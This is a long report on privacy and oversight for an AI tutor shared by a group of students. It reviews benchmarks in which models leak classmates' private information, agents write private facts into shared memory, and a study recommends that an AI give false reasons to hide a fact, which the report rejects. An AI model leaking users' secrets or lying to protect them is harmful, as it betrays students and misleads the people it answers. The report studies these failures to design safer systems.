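Lane and Kageler (2026), in *CSTutorBench*, name privacy, limited budgets and the need for local control as reasons for schools to want a small model they can run themselves. With such a model, students' chats don't have to go to an outside company.

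But a local model only keeps Ben's information from the company, and the tutor can still reveal it to Dan. Every small model in MuPPET leaked private information in more than half of the group conversations. So a school that moved to a local model for privacy could end up with more leaks between classmates, which many children would probably mind more than the company having their information.

The small models in MuPPET are old, and newer ones may do better. Lane and Kageler compared 11 models as programming tutors for middle school students, and the models scored from 49% to 89%. One with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training) scored 79%, ahead of one with 120 billion. Lane and Kageler didn't test whether the models keep information private, so a school that wants a local model should test that itself, in a group.

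### One agent that knows everything, or several that know less

MuPPET covers an assistant that holds one person's secrets, but a shared tutor holds everyone's. *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) studies AI systems shared in this way in workplaces such as hospitals and universities. In each of its 265 scenarios, a team shares an AI system and a task such as scheduling an event or assigning work.

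Every fact in a scenario has one label for whether the task needs it and a second for who may see it. A class needs both labels. If the table is choosing a day for its presentation, everyone needs to know that Ben is away on Thursday, but not that he is seeing a specialist. The teacher may see his last test score, but it has no bearing on the date. When human annotators checked a sample, they agreed with the first label in 86.5% of cases and the second in 80.6%.

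Gupta and colleagues compared three designs. In the first, a single agent has all the information. In the coordinated design, each person has an agent that holds only that person's information, and all messages pass through a coordinator. In the peer-to-peer design, the personal agents contact each other directly. All of them had strict privacy instructions. These are the results for Claude Fable 5.1, one of the strongest of the eight models:

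| Design | Unsuitable facts used (%) | Hidden facts that reached the wrong person (%) | Needed facts found (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 40.3 | 100 | 98.7 | 83.3 |
| Coordinated | 18.1 | 13.0 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| Peer-to-peer | 11.4 | 10.2 | 67.5 | 71.1 |

The 100% follows from how Gupta and colleagues define exposure. Because everyone uses the same agent, they count every hidden fact as exposed, whether or not the agent told anyone. The figures in the first column were measured, and six of the other seven models followed the same pattern. The exception, Kimi-K2.5, used more unsuitable facts in the coordinated design than as a single agent. On average, a single agent used 36.8% of the unsuitable facts, compared with 26.4% in the coordinated design and 19.0% in the peer-to-peer one. A fact counts as used if it appeared in any of three runs, so the percentages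 for a single run would be somewhat lower.

Splitting up the information reduces leaks, partly because the agents share less of everything, including what the task needs. Depending on the model and the design, between 79.6% and 100% of runs leaked something or missed a needed fact.

Gupta and colleagues gave agents running on GPT-5.6-Sol a memory, made up of a private store for each agent and a common store that all of them could read. With memory, the agents found 14 to 25 percentage points more of the facts they needed. They also sent fewer messages, with fewer unsuitable facts in them, so a test of the messages alone would have shown an improvement. But the share of hidden facts that reached the wrong person rose from 15–28%, depending on the privacy instructions, to 36–50%, because agents wrote private facts into stores that others could read.

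How often a private fact surfaces also depends on its connection to the task. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the single agent, personal facts unrelated to the task surfaced 0.2% of the time, private details attached to a needed fact 35.7%, and facts that only looked relevant 42.9%. So the tutor is unlikely to tell the table about Ben's parents' divorce while explaining fractions. It is much more likely to mention his learning difficulty, because that seems to explain why he needs more time.

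### Separate notes for each student

The surest way to keep a student's information from classmates is to leave it out of the model's input when the model talks with them. The program around the model can store each student's notes separately and load only Amira's when the model talks with Amira. In the group channel, the program loads only what all four students may know.

The program should also decide where new notes go. In PiSAs, the agents made that choice themselves, and many private facts ended up in the common store. One simple rule would keep anything from a private channel in that student's store unless the student or the teacher moves it.

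Removing names isn't enough to keep students anonymous. *ITAS* (2026) describes a tutoring system for university courses that replaces students' identities before the agent that reports to instructors reads any data. But what a student asked or failed to understand can still identify them. If a tutor tells a table of four that "one of you mixed up the numerator and the denominator," the others can probably work out who it was.

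ChatGPT's group chats kept memory separate in much the same way. According to TechPlugged's *ChatGPT Group Chats Go Global With New Privacy Rules and Collaborative Tools*, ChatGPT brought nothing from anyone's personal memory into a group of up to 20 people and saved nothing from the group to its long-term memory. According to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to start or join a new group since 9 July 2026, though people can still read their old ones. OpenAI's stated reason for retiring the feature is to keep the product simple, not a problem with privacy.

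Keeping personal memory out of group chats can be inconvenient. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained about having to repeat the same context in groups and about ChatGPT treating the group's creator like a stranger. The user proposed a switch that would load only the creator's memory. That might be harmless for friends planning a holiday, but in a class the creator is often the teacher, whose notes may cover all four students.

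If the tutor can't access private notes when it works in the group channel, it has no record that Chloe needs short sentences. The teacher can solve this by telling the tutor to use short sentences with the whole table, which doesn't reveal who needs them and probably helps Ben too.

### Checking each message before it goes out

Some private facts will still reach the model, for instance when a student types one into the group channel and then regrets it. A separate program can check every message before sending it. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, built such a check for systems of several AI agents working together. It looks for protected facts in each message and removes or disguises only those that the particular recipient may not have.

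Suppose the tutor drafts this message to Ben: "Question 2 is next, and your support plan gives you ten extra minutes." The check allows the whole message in Ben's private channel. In the group channel, it removes the part about the support plan because Amira, Chloe and Dan would see it.

In Ogundoyin and Ikram's tests, 96.7% of unauthorised disclosures got through without any check, and 29.3% got through with a check on each recipient. Removing every sensitive fact did about as well, at 28.3%, but it preserved only 20.5% of the information recipients were entitled to, compared with 94.1% for the check. In a class, removing every sensitive fact could mean that Ben never hears about his ten minutes and so doesn't get them.

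Of the disclosures that remained, 95.5% happened because the program didn't detect the protected fact in the text. A check that searches for the words "learning difficulty" will miss "we'll take the reading slowly, as usual". In PiSAs, too, filters meant that fewer needed facts were found. As a single agent without a filter, GPT-5.6-Sol used 24.8% of the unsuitable facts and found 97.0% of the needed ones. Two filters reduced its use of unsuitable facts to about 6%, but they also reduced the share of needed facts it found to between 75% and 78%.

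### Passing on the need without the reason

If a group message has to mention an adjustment, the tutor can state what should happen and leave out why. For example, it can say "We'll start question 3 at ten past" without adding that somebody needs the time, and certainly without saying who.

Models can follow this advice literally and still give the reason away. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *InferPriv*, had five models write routine messages, such as a reply about a hotel booking, for users whose notes revealed something private. When told not to overshare, three of the models named the private fact in fewer than 1% of cases. Another model then read each message and made three guesses about the sender. From those three models' messages, the guesser identified the fact in 16% to 25% of cases, counting a case if any of five replies gave the fact away and subtracting the rate for users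 whose notes didn't contain it.

A typical clue was a request for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge to store medical supplies, which together suggest diabetes. Setting GPT-6.1-Sol to reason longer before replying didn't reliably help. Huang and colleagues recommend asking whether the room has a fridge without mentioning medicine, and getting the user's approval before sending a message that could still reveal private information.

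Ben's classmates can guess more easily than that model because they sit beside him, see his screen and remember what happened last week. If the tutor posts "Ben, here's your version with the larger print and fewer questions", careful wording won't hide that he gets different work. The tutor can instead offer the choice to everybody in the group channel ("there's a shorter version if you'd like one") or send Ben his version privately. The open offer works only if some of the others take it now and then, so it has to be useful to them as well.

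### Moving to a private channel

Ben may raise the subject himself by writing "do I still get extra time?" in the group channel. The tutor should answer in his private channel and continue the lesson in the group. Repeating his question or thanking him for sharing it would only draw attention to it.

Switching to a private message can also reveal that a student is being treated differently. If the tutor often writes "Ben, I've sent you a message" and never does this with Amira, the others will notice. It helps if the tutor routinely sends everyone private messages, for example after each group explanation, and doesn't announce them. When students share a table, a notification that shows the first line of a message can expose it to classmates despite the software's other precautions.

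A private channel keeps classmates from seeing what the tutor tells Ben about himself, but the tutor could tell Chloe about Ben in her own channel, so the separate stores are still necessary. MuPPET's private setting had fewer leaks than its group setting, but it did have some.

### When a classmate asks about Ben

Sooner or later Dan will ask, "Why does Ben get easier questions?" *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of protecting a fact when someone asks about it. In its 792 scenarios, an AI drafts replies for a user who wants to keep something private, such as a job interview they are hiding from a supervisor. The AI can avoid the subject, give a vaguer but true answer, or substitute a plausible false reason. The AI then gets two ordinary follow-up questions from another model.

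After the follow-ups, the share of private facts that an outside model could name exactly rose by 11.8 percentage points for giving vague answers, 8.3 for avoiding the subject and 3.9 for giving a false reason. A vague answer shows that there is something to find out and roughly where to look. Xiao and colleagues conclude that giving a false reason best balances privacy and usefulness.

A tutor should not follow that advice, because it would be lying to Dan and Ben would have to keep up a story he didn't choose. The figures also support lying in this case less than the paper's conclusion suggests. The paper scores leakage from 0 to 1, with half a point when the outside model guesses only the right category. After the follow-ups, avoiding the subject leaked least, with an average score of 0.16 over the seven models, compared with 0.22 for the false reason and 0.24 for vagueness. It did worse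 overall because the person asking was less satisfied and the user less often got what they wanted. But Dan has no claim to an answer about Ben, so his dissatisfaction matters much less than a supervisor's.

When Dan asks about a classmate, the tutor can tell him that it doesn't discuss one student's work with another, and then ask about his own question. It always has to answer this way, whichever student he asks about. If it replies "no, nothing special" about Amira but declines to answer about Ben, Dan can infer that there is something to know about Ben. Praise causes the same problem. If the tutor tells the table that Amira got full marks, its silence about the others suggests that they didn't.

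Sometimes a classmate asks out of kindness. If Chloe wants to know how to help Ben, the tutor can suggest that she ask him, or it can give her general advice on explaining fractions to a friend, neither of which requires Ben's file.

### Small chances over many replies

Suppose each of the tutor's replies has a 1% chance of leaking a student's information, independently of the others. Over 200 replies, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, and the average number of leaks is two.

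In the invented lesson log, the four students made 30 requests, so they would get 200 replies in about seven lessons. A class of 24 making requests at the same rate would get 180 replies in a single lesson, with an 84% chance of a leak. To keep the chance below 10% over 200 replies, the tutor could leak in at most about one reply in 1,900. A test of 100 replies with no leaks can't show that a tutor leaks that rarely.

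Real replies don't leak independently of each other. If the program has loaded the wrong file, the tutor may leak from it in reply after reply, but it can't leak a file that isn't there. For the same average leak rate, clustering makes a leak-free month more likely but a bad day worse. The chance of a leak may also grow during a lesson, since some models in Muses-Bench kept secrets less well as the rounds went on.

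A school should report a usefulness score beside the leak rate, and its tests should include questions that the tutor ought to answer. A tutor that refuses to discuss anything personal could have a leak rate of zero, but it would fail Ben when he asks what his own support plan allows, and Chloe when she asks it to remember which words she found hard. It might also refuse to explain a common mistake to the table because Ben made it in private, even though it could use an invented example with different numbers. Leaks tend to produce complaints, while a student who is refused needlessly may just stop asking.

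## Deciding what teachers, parents and the school may see

Even if Amira, Chloe and Dan can't read Ben's chat, someone still has to decide which adults may. His teacher has to plan the next lesson, his mother wants to know how he is getting on, and the school has to protect him. A company also stores the text. A setting that makes chats "visible to adults" would show each of them far more than they need.

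### Four kinds of disclosure

Suppose Chloe spends ten minutes in her private channel. She asks three times what "denominator" means and gets two problems wrong. She also writes that she feels stupid and that her brother used to help her before he moved out.

The teacher might learn from a progress summary of this chat that Chloe can add fractions but doesn't know the vocabulary. Teachers ask for summaries because they can't read 24 chats after every lesson, and parents want to know how their child is doing. Chloe loses little if the summary is accurate, but a language model usually writes it and can make mistakes. If the teacher reads that Chloe can't add fractions, she may be given easier maths when she only needed a word explained.

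A full transcript also shows what Chloe said about her brother, the word "stupid" and every wrong attempt. A teacher may want to read it to see where she got stuck, a parent to find out what a machine tells her child, and the school to look into a complaint. But if they read it, Chloe can no longer make mistakes in private, and people she didn't choose to tell learn about her family.

A safety alert immediately sends one passage to one member of staff, because the school can't protect a child from something it doesn't know about. The student no longer controls who hears about it or when. If the alert was a mistake, an adult has read something private for no reason.

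The company also holds the students' chats, which it needs to run the tutor and may want for developing products. Students can't see this use, so they can't adjust to it as they might to a teacher looking over their shoulder. How much privacy they lose depends on how long the company keeps the chats and who else gets them.

### When a US parent may inspect a chat

In the United States, parents' access depends mainly on the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974. The regulations in the US Department of Education's *FERPA* apply to schools that receive money from the department's programmes. They define an education record as information that relates directly to a student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains in any form.

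The definition doesn't mention AI tutors, but a private chat saved under Ben's name seems to meet both conditions, even if it is on the company's computers. If nobody saves the chat, there is nothing to inspect. A conversation Ben has with a chatbot at home, on his own account, isn't the school's record either. The definition also excludes notes that a teacher keeps as a personal memory aid and shows to nobody except a substitute. The notes the tutor stores about Ben probably don't qualify for this exception, because other people can open them.

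Ben's mother may inspect his records until he turns 18, when the right passes to him. The school must comply within a reasonable time, and no later than 45 days after her request. It must also answer reasonable requests for an explanation. She can ask the school to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading. If it refuses, she can have a hearing, and if she loses, she can add a statement that stays with the record. So she can challenge a note by the tutor that Ben "gives up easily". Whoever sets up the tutor should limit its notes to things the school could defend at a hearing, such as which problems he solved after which hints.

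This right requires a school to respond to requests, but not to send out transcripts unasked or give parents an app with a live feed. The regulations would still allow the school to share Ben's own records with his mother if it chose to.

A teacher may see a record without the parent's consent only if the school has determined that the teacher has a legitimate educational interest in it. Ben's maths teacher has such an interest in Ben's maths chats, but his sports coach probably doesn't. The company can count as a school official if it does work that employees would otherwise do, the school directly controls how the company uses the records, and the company obeys the limits on passing them on.

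### When the chat names another child

Group channels make inspection harder because, when a record contains information on several students, a parent may see or be told about only the part concerning their own child. The US Department of Education's *May parents or eligible students be provided access to education records* repeats this rule for families and schools but gives no examples.

Suppose Ben's mother asks for the transcript of the group channel. The tutor's hint to Ben is about him, so she may see it. Chloe's question about the word "denominator" isn't about Ben, so the school leaves it out. Dan's message, "Ben got 3 out of 10 again", is about Ben but also shows how Dan behaves. The school could tell Ben's mother that a classmate mentioned his mark, without showing the message or naming Dan.

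Removing Dan's name may not be enough. Information also counts as identifying if someone in the school community could work out from it, with reasonable certainty, who the student is, or if the school reasonably believes that the person asking already knows. Ben has probably told his mother who said it. The rule doesn't settle how much of such a message she may see, so a person at the school has to decide.

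Software can prepare the transcript by marking who wrote each message and whom it concerns, but a person should check the transcript before it is released. The program in *Educator Attention* often picked the wrong recipient, even with only two children to choose from. Keeping personal matters out of the group channel is a simpler way to reduce the problem.

### What the company may do with US children's data

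The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) normally requires companies that run online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. The parent can later review that information, have it deleted and refuse further collection, although the company may then end the service for that child.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) tightened these duties, and companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. They now need a written policy stating why they keep children's data and when they will delete it, and they may not keep it indefinitely. They also need separate consent before giving the data to third parties, unless the service can't work without sharing it. The Commission states that giving data to others for training AI never counts as necessary. A tutor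 company may therefore send Ben's message to the firm whose model answers him, but would need separate consent to let that firm train on the message.

A company may collect a recording of a child's voice without consent to answer a request, but only if it collects nothing else, uses the recording for nothing else and deletes it immediately. A spoken tutor that keeps recordings so that teachers can listen later can't rely on this exception.

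The Federal Trade Commission had also proposed specific provisions for schools, but it left them out of the final rule because the Department of Education was planning changes to its own regulations. Schools therefore still depend on older guidance from the Commission's staff. Under that guidance, a school can consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for the school's benefit and for no other commercial purpose, and if the school can review and delete the data. The staff recommend that the school or district make the decision, not an individual teacher, and that schools consider letting parents review what the company has collected.

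Congress has not filled the gap for chatbots. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *Children's Online Privacy in 2026* (2026) reports that the House passed a broader children's online safety bill on 29 June, but none of the bills on AI chatbots had made significant progress.

### The rules in the UK

In the UK, children hold the rights over their own personal data. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, advises companies to give children, and parents where appropriate, tools to see, correct and erase the child's data (*Recommended actions in the Children's code*).

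The children's code sets out how online services should treat children's data, including when parents monitor a child. Under the ICO's *Parental controls*, a service that allows this should show the child a clear sign, such as a lit-up icon, while monitoring is active. It should also give parents information about the child's right to privacy.

But the code may not apply to a shared tutor. According to the ICO's *The Children’s code and education technologies (edtech)*, it doesn't cover a company that sells only through schools, processes data only for the school's educational functions and does nothing beyond the school's instructions. If the company also uses the chats to develop products, the code applies, whatever the contract calls the company. The code doesn't require an exempt company to show Chloe an icon, though general data protection law still requires fairness and openness. A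 school that wants the icon should put it in the contract.

In England, companies and schools also have guidance from the Department for Education's *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards updated on 19 January 2026. These standards come closer than the other official texts to specifying which adult should see what. The department expects a tutor to log what students type and what it replies. It also expects teachers to get reports on how long each student used the tutor, how often they asked it to do their thinking for them, and how much personal or emotional information they shared. Reports on that last point should not directly disclose what the student wrote.

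Alerts about a possible danger to a child go to the school's designated safeguarding lead, the member of staff responsible for child protection. The school has to enter that person's contact details before switching the product on. Companies should store only the minimum data needed for monitoring and safeguarding, and limit access to authorised staff. The section on monitoring doesn't provide for reports to parents.

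If the tutor reports to a teacher that Chloe's chat was unusually personal, even without the content, the teacher may ask her about it, and she then has to either explain or lie. It would be better to send such a report to the safeguarding lead, who can judge whether anyone should ask.

Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that, since 12 May 2026, the UK regulator has been required to prepare a code on AI that includes guidance on children's data. The government also plans a statutory code for digital education, according to Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection*.

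### What auditors found at school technology companies

In *Edtech examined* (2026), the ICO describes its 2024–2025 audits of 28 companies whose products are widely used in UK schools. The audits cover school technology in general, so they show how such companies handle pupils' data but not what AI tutors do with chats.

The main finding, reported by Schools Week, was that ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools. Most companies also applied one retention period to every school, according to the news site DIGIT, so schools couldn't choose how long their pupils' information was kept. Some companies said they would delete data but instead removed the identifying details and kept it for their own purposes. One company was indefinitely keeping supposedly anonymous data that could still be linked to a person. The same could happen to Chloe's sentence about her brother.

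The ICO made 596 recommendations, and the companies accepted 98% of them. It received no evidence that the shortcomings had harmed children, but this is weak reassurance because families can't complain about uses they never hear of. The companies had also volunteered for the audits, so those that didn't take part may be worse. A spokesperson for the suppliers' trade body told Schools Week that the ICO had found substantial evidence of good practice. The ICO didn't name any company, and a critic in the same article objected that schools can't tell which products had the problems.

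A school therefore has to ask for itself. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the ICO recommends switching off non-essential features by default and overseeing subcontractors more closely, including getting the school's authorisation before they access children's data. For an AI tutor, the most important subcontractor is often the firm that supplies the language model.

Companies' own descriptions can help a school decide what to ask. Third Space Learning's *DfE Generative AI Product Safety Standards* contrasts strong and weak supplier answers on each of the English standards and explains how the company's spoken maths tutor, Skye, meets each standard, though this is the company's assessment of its own product. Before buying any tutor, a school should create a fictional student, have a few conversations as that student, and then log in as the teacher, the parent and the safeguarding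 lead. Within an hour, the school can find out what each of them can open, whether the student gets any sign of it, and whether the school can turn that access off.

### Open transcripts or a place to make mistakes

Supporters of open transcripts can point out that a summary written by a model may be wrong, and that nobody can check it without the transcript. The tutor may also have explained fractions badly, or treated Chloe differently because of her English, and neither would appear in a list of topics covered. Parents can add that they are responsible for an eleven-year-old and would be allowed to listen if a human tutor came to the house. Many students already feel that AI distances them from their teachers, and a tutor that hides their difficulties could make this worse.

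These are good reasons for letting someone read a transcript, but not for letting every teacher and parent read all of them. To check the tutor, one trained member of staff can read a random sample with the names removed. If a summary looks wrong, the teacher and Chloe can open that part of the chat together. The comparison with a human tutor at home is also an argument against a permanent feed of transcripts, because few parents sit through every lesson, and the child can see them when they do.

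The argument for a protected space is that learners have to make mistakes. If Chloe thinks her teacher sees each one, she may stop asking the tutor what "denominator" means, or ask a chatbot at home, where the school gets no alert if something is wrong. Her teacher already sees mistakes in the exercise book she chooses to hand in, but the chat also records her first guesses, how long she hesitated and what she wrote when she was upset.

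The English standards set out no evidence on how much being watched changes what students ask. A school can get some idea by alternating between open transcripts for three weeks and summaries for the next three in the same classes, telling students each time. If students admit confusion less often under open transcripts but do no better on the exercises, they are probably hiding it. The school would also have to ask students whether they have moved to another chatbot, because the log won't show that.

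How adults use the chat may matter more to many students than whether adults can see it. A teacher who reads that Chloe made six mistakes can use this to teach her or to lower her grade, and Chloe has more to fear from the lower grade. The school can prevent this by promising that nothing in a private channel counts towards a grade. It can't promise complete secrecy, because parents may have a legal right to see the record and the school has to act when someone is in danger. Telling students that a chat is private when it isn't would be worse than telling them it is open, because they would write things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

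### Why most alerts can be wrong

When real danger is rare, even an accurate detector sends mostly false alerts. Suppose students at a school have 10,000 private chats in a month, and ten of these chats contain a sign of real danger. The detector catches 90% of those ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It therefore misses one chat that shows real danger, and it sends 9 genuine alerts and about 100 false ones, so only about 8% of its alerts are genuine.

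If staff spend ten minutes on each alert, they need about 18 hours a month. They may start to skim and overlook a genuine alert among the false ones. A stricter detector that catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.1% would send 7 genuine alerts and 10 false ones. Checking those would take under three hours, but the detector would miss three children instead of one.

The school can use both settings. An alert from the stricter one can trigger an immediate call, while the safeguarding lead reviews the other 92 alerts, two of them genuine, by the end of the day. The tutor still misses one child, so students need other ways to reach an adult, and staff should never take the absence of an alert as a sign that all is well.

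The English standards list many signs of distress that a product should detect, including negative emotional language, mentions of anxiety, a sudden increase in requests for help, heavy use at night and repeated refusal to end a session. They set no limit on false or missed alerts. Several of these signs are common in an ordinary maths lesson, where a student who writes "I hate this" is usually complaining about the work. Others may be hard to detect if a student writes in another language. The department expects filters for harmful content to work across languages and common misspellings, and a school should test alerts in the same way, using invented messages in Chloe's first language as well as in English. It should ask the company for the rates of false and missed alerts, and how many real chats those rates are based on. The school also needs somebody to read the alerts, however quickly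 they arrive.

The department also lets companies and schools agree how quickly a high-risk alert must reach the safeguarding lead. They need to decide what happens to an alert sent at eleven at night or during the holidays. If nobody will read it until Monday, the tutor has to tell the student so and give the number of a crisis service.

### Chloe asks the tutor not to tell

Chloe writes to the tutor, "please dont tell teacher i am lost". Her teacher could help her if he knew she was lost, and he needs to know before he moves the class on. But if the tutor reports exactly what she wrote, she has good reason never to admit it again.

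The tutor shouldn't promise to keep quiet. Under the English standards it must not use language that suggests secrecy, and the promise would be false anyway. It could answer that her teacher will see which topics she is still working on but not the words she typed. (The standards also advise against phrases such as "I think", so the tutor should describe what the system does without talking about itself as a person.)

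Chloe can still have some say in how the teacher finds out. The tutor can offer to help her write a short message to him, or she can carry on until the end of the lesson and see whether the word list helps. The summary then reports that she can add fractions and needs support with the vocabulary. It doesn't mention that she asked the tutor not to tell, since this would embarrass her without helping him teach.

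If the teacher asks whether Chloe is coping, the tutor's answer matches the summary. Hiding the difficulty would break the teacher's trust in every other summary. But if a student is lost for weeks and asks the tutor each time to hide it, the teacher should hear that ordinary help isn't working.

### Dan hints at harm at home

After asking for the answer four times, Dan writes, "you dont get it, he checks my marks, last time was really bad". Perhaps his father shouted at him, or someone hit him. The tutor can't tell which, and it shouldn't question Dan to find out. The English standards advise against drawing students into conversations about sensitive personal matters, and a trained adult will handle the questioning better.

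The tutor tells Dan in his private channel that his message is going to the safeguarding lead, names that person and explains how to reach them now. It also tells him what to do if he is in immediate danger. The standards list teachers, family, peers and crisis services as sources of human help, but the tutor leaves out family here because a parent may be the danger. If Dan replies that he was joking, the alert still goes out, with his reply included.

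The alert contains only the message, a few lines before and after it, and the time, and it doesn't go to the rest of the staff. The safeguarding lead also needs a way to stop any automatic messages home, because a weekly summary reporting that Dan asked for the answer 20 times could lead to another bad evening for him.

In the US, the regulations on education records give both parents full rights unless a court order, a state law or a legally binding document specifically takes those rights away, so a hint in a chat isn't enough. If Dan's father asks for the transcript, the school should get legal advice before it releases anything. It can't delete the chat instead, because it may not destroy records while a request for them is open.

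### Who sees what

The table below is one way to apply all this, subject to local law. Before the first lesson, the school gives students the last column in plain language, with a translation for Chloe, and repeats it from time to time. An icon appears in the private channel whenever somebody opens a transcript, unless the safeguarding lead decides showing it would put the student at risk.

| Information | Who sees it | When | What the student is told beforehand |
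|---|---|---|---|
| Progress summary | Teacher and student | After each lesson | Your teacher sees what you are working on and how much help you used. You can read the summary and correct it. |
| Summary for home | Parent or guardian | Once a term, after the teacher has checked it | Your family gets a short report on your progress, without anything you typed. |
| Private transcript | The teacher or another named member of staff | Only for a reason that the school records, such as a complaint or a disputed summary | An adult can open this chat if there is a reason. It never counts towards your grade. |
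| Private transcript, at a parent's request | The parent, for their own child only | After the school has checked it for other children's information and for danger, and within the legal deadline | Your parents may have a right to read this chat. |
| Group transcript | The teacher and the students in the group; parents see only what concerns their own child | During the lesson and until the school deletes it | Everyone in your group and your teacher can read this. |
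| Sample for checking the tutor | One trained member of staff | Each month, with names removed | Someone reads a few chats to check that the tutor works properly. |
| Safety alert | The safeguarding lead or a deputy | At once in school hours; otherwise at a stated time, with a crisis number for the student | If you write that someone may be in danger, the safeguarding lead will hear about it. The tutor can't keep that secret. |
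| Data held by the company | Company staff repairing a fault that the school has reported | Until the deletion date set by the school | The company deletes your chats at the end of the school year and may not train AI on them. |

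## Leading a discussion among students at different levels

Suppose the table is working on 1/2 + 1/3 in the group channel. Amira posts 5/6 after twenty seconds. Chloe posts 2/5, because she added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. Dan asks whether 5/6 is right, and Ben is still drawing. The tutor has four choices to make, and every option has a drawback for someone.

| Option | Who gains | Who pays for it |
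|---|---|---|
| Speak now | Dan, who gets a reply | Ben, who can't finish on his own |
| Wait | Ben, who has time to think | Amira, who has nothing to do |
| Address one student | Ben, if the tutor asks him | The other three, who wait for his answer |
| Address the whole table | Amira, who answers first | Ben and Chloe, who need longer to write |
| Correct in public | Ben, if he was about to make the same mistake | Chloe, whose mistake becomes the topic |
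| Correct in private | Chloe, who keeps her mistake to herself | Ben, who never hears the correction |
| Move on | Amira | Ben and Chloe |
| Go back | Ben and Chloe | Amira |

### When to speak

*To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) compared language models with human experts on when to step into an online discussion. The models stepped in too readily and decided inconsistently. The experts were cautious, and more confident when they chose to stay out.

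An AI that talks a lot can also reduce how much people say to each other. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), groups of three had five minutes per round to agree on charity donations. They took about 15 turns per round without an AI and 10 to 14 with one. The total number of messages still rose because the AI added its own, about once a minute in one version. In a student discussion this would be a loss, because students also learn from each other.

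Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, tried to teach a model when to hold back. They recruited 432 adults in 144 groups of three. Each group had three conversations, in which it discussed a political question, negotiated over real money and chose a charity. An AI facilitator joined all 432 conversations, following instructions the researchers had written for each task. Other models then used 300 of the conversations, along with the participants' comments and the results, to write a list of rules. After each revision, a judge model compared what the facilitator would do under the new list and the old one, and the program dropped rules that did harm or that the facilitator never used. The final list, called GUIDE here after the method, has 53 rules and covers all three tasks.

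Many of the rules are about silence. For example, after one participant asks another a question, the facilitator waits 30 to 45 seconds for the answer. On conversations held back for testing, the judge preferred GUIDE's decisions to the original facilitator's 61.4% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

The judge itself needed correcting first. Its early version agreed poorly with human raters (0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and produced a rule to speak every so many turns, whatever was happening. Agreement rose to 0.70 when Liu and colleagues made it identify the state of the discussion before judging anything else. Human raters agreed with each other only 47% of the time, so there is often no obviously right moment to speak. The judge's six states carry over fairly well to a maths lesson:

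| State | Example at the table | What the tutor does |
|---|---|---|
| Productive | Amira and Dan respond to each other's reasons | Stays silent |
| Shallow | Everyone writes "5/6, ok" and nobody explains it | Asks for reasons |
| Confused | Two students are solving different problems | Restates the problem at once |
| Stalled | Nobody has written for a long time | Asks one named student one question |
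| Unproductive | Dan writes "did you even try?" | Restates the disagreement neutrally |
| Settled | They have compared reasons and agree | Confirms briefly and moves on |

These states describe the group rather than its members, which is a problem when students are at different levels. A discussion counts as productive if at least two people are exchanging reasons. Amira and Dan could have a productive discussion while Ben and Chloe understand none of it, and the tutor would stay silent.

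### GUIDE in live groups

Liu and colleagues then tried GUIDE in 462 conversations with 154 new groups.

| Measure | Original instructions | GUIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety (1–5) | 4.62 | 4.67 |
| Comfort in speaking (1–5) | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| Friction and anger (1–5) | 1.60 | 1.42 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity | 88.2% | 83.8% |
| Groups that reached a deal in the negotiation | 90.3% | 89.6% |
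| Deals in which the shares added up correctly | 84.6% | 76.8% |
| Facilitator's messages per conversation | 5.3 | 4.0 |

Friction clearly fell, and the facilitator sent fewer messages. The gains in safety (p = 0.057) and comfort (p = 0.049) are tiny and of borderline statistical significance. The worse task results could all be due to chance, but one would worry a maths teacher because it involves arithmetic. The proportion of deals whose shares added up to less than the money available, such as a $10 pot split into shares totalling $9, rose from 2.3% to 8.7%. This could also be chance, given how many results the team tested, but a facilitator that speaks less has fewer opportunities to catch arithmetic mistakes.

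Members of the same group also gave more similar ratings of friction under GUIDE, which Liu and colleagues interpret as a sign of a fairer experience. Part of this similarity may come from the scale, because ratings have less room to differ when their average is close to 1, the lowest possible rating.

The comparison wasn't randomised. The second set of participants was more sceptical of AI from the start, and they found the facilitator less useful for getting things done even after the analysis adjusted for this. Those who began in favour of AI and ended disappointed had mostly been in groups where the facilitator said less than usual. The study had no groups without a facilitator, and none of its participants were trying to learn anything.

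### Which messages the tutor can see

*LLM Bazaar* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes software that supports groups of students learning to program. Programs called listeners detect events such as a finished task or a statement that needs explaining. Other programs, called actors, propose replies, each with a priority and an expiry time. An output coordinator then posts one reply or none. If a hint for Ben competes with a new problem for Amira, the outcome depends partly on these priorities. A school could inspect and change them, which is harder when a single model decides everything.

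The language model in LLM Bazaar receives only the most recent messages (five, in the paper's example). If Ben asks a question and Dan and Amira write the next five messages, the model no longer receives Ben's question. Students who write often can therefore displace questions from those who write less. A longer window would help. The software also stores the whole chat, so a school's developer could add a listener that tracks each student's unanswered questions. Wu and colleagues describe a design and report no results on learning.

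### Assessing each student before addressing the group

In *ClinTutor-R1*, He, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a tutor that must assess every student in writing before it speaks. It teaches medical students on a ward round, where a doctor leads trainees of different levels towards a diagnosis. Privacy rules make recordings of real rounds hard to get, so the team built a simulator, ClinEdu, in which language models play the patient and the students. Its 300 student profiles include a first-year who knows the textbook well but goes along with more confident classmates.

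Each simulated round follows the same steps:

1. The patient describes the problem, and every student privately sends the tutor a short analysis.
2. The tutor notes how far the discussion has got and what it should teach next.
3. It assesses each student separately, then the group, including what they agree on, where they differ and what they have all missed.
4. It drafts a message to the whole group, normally ending in a question.
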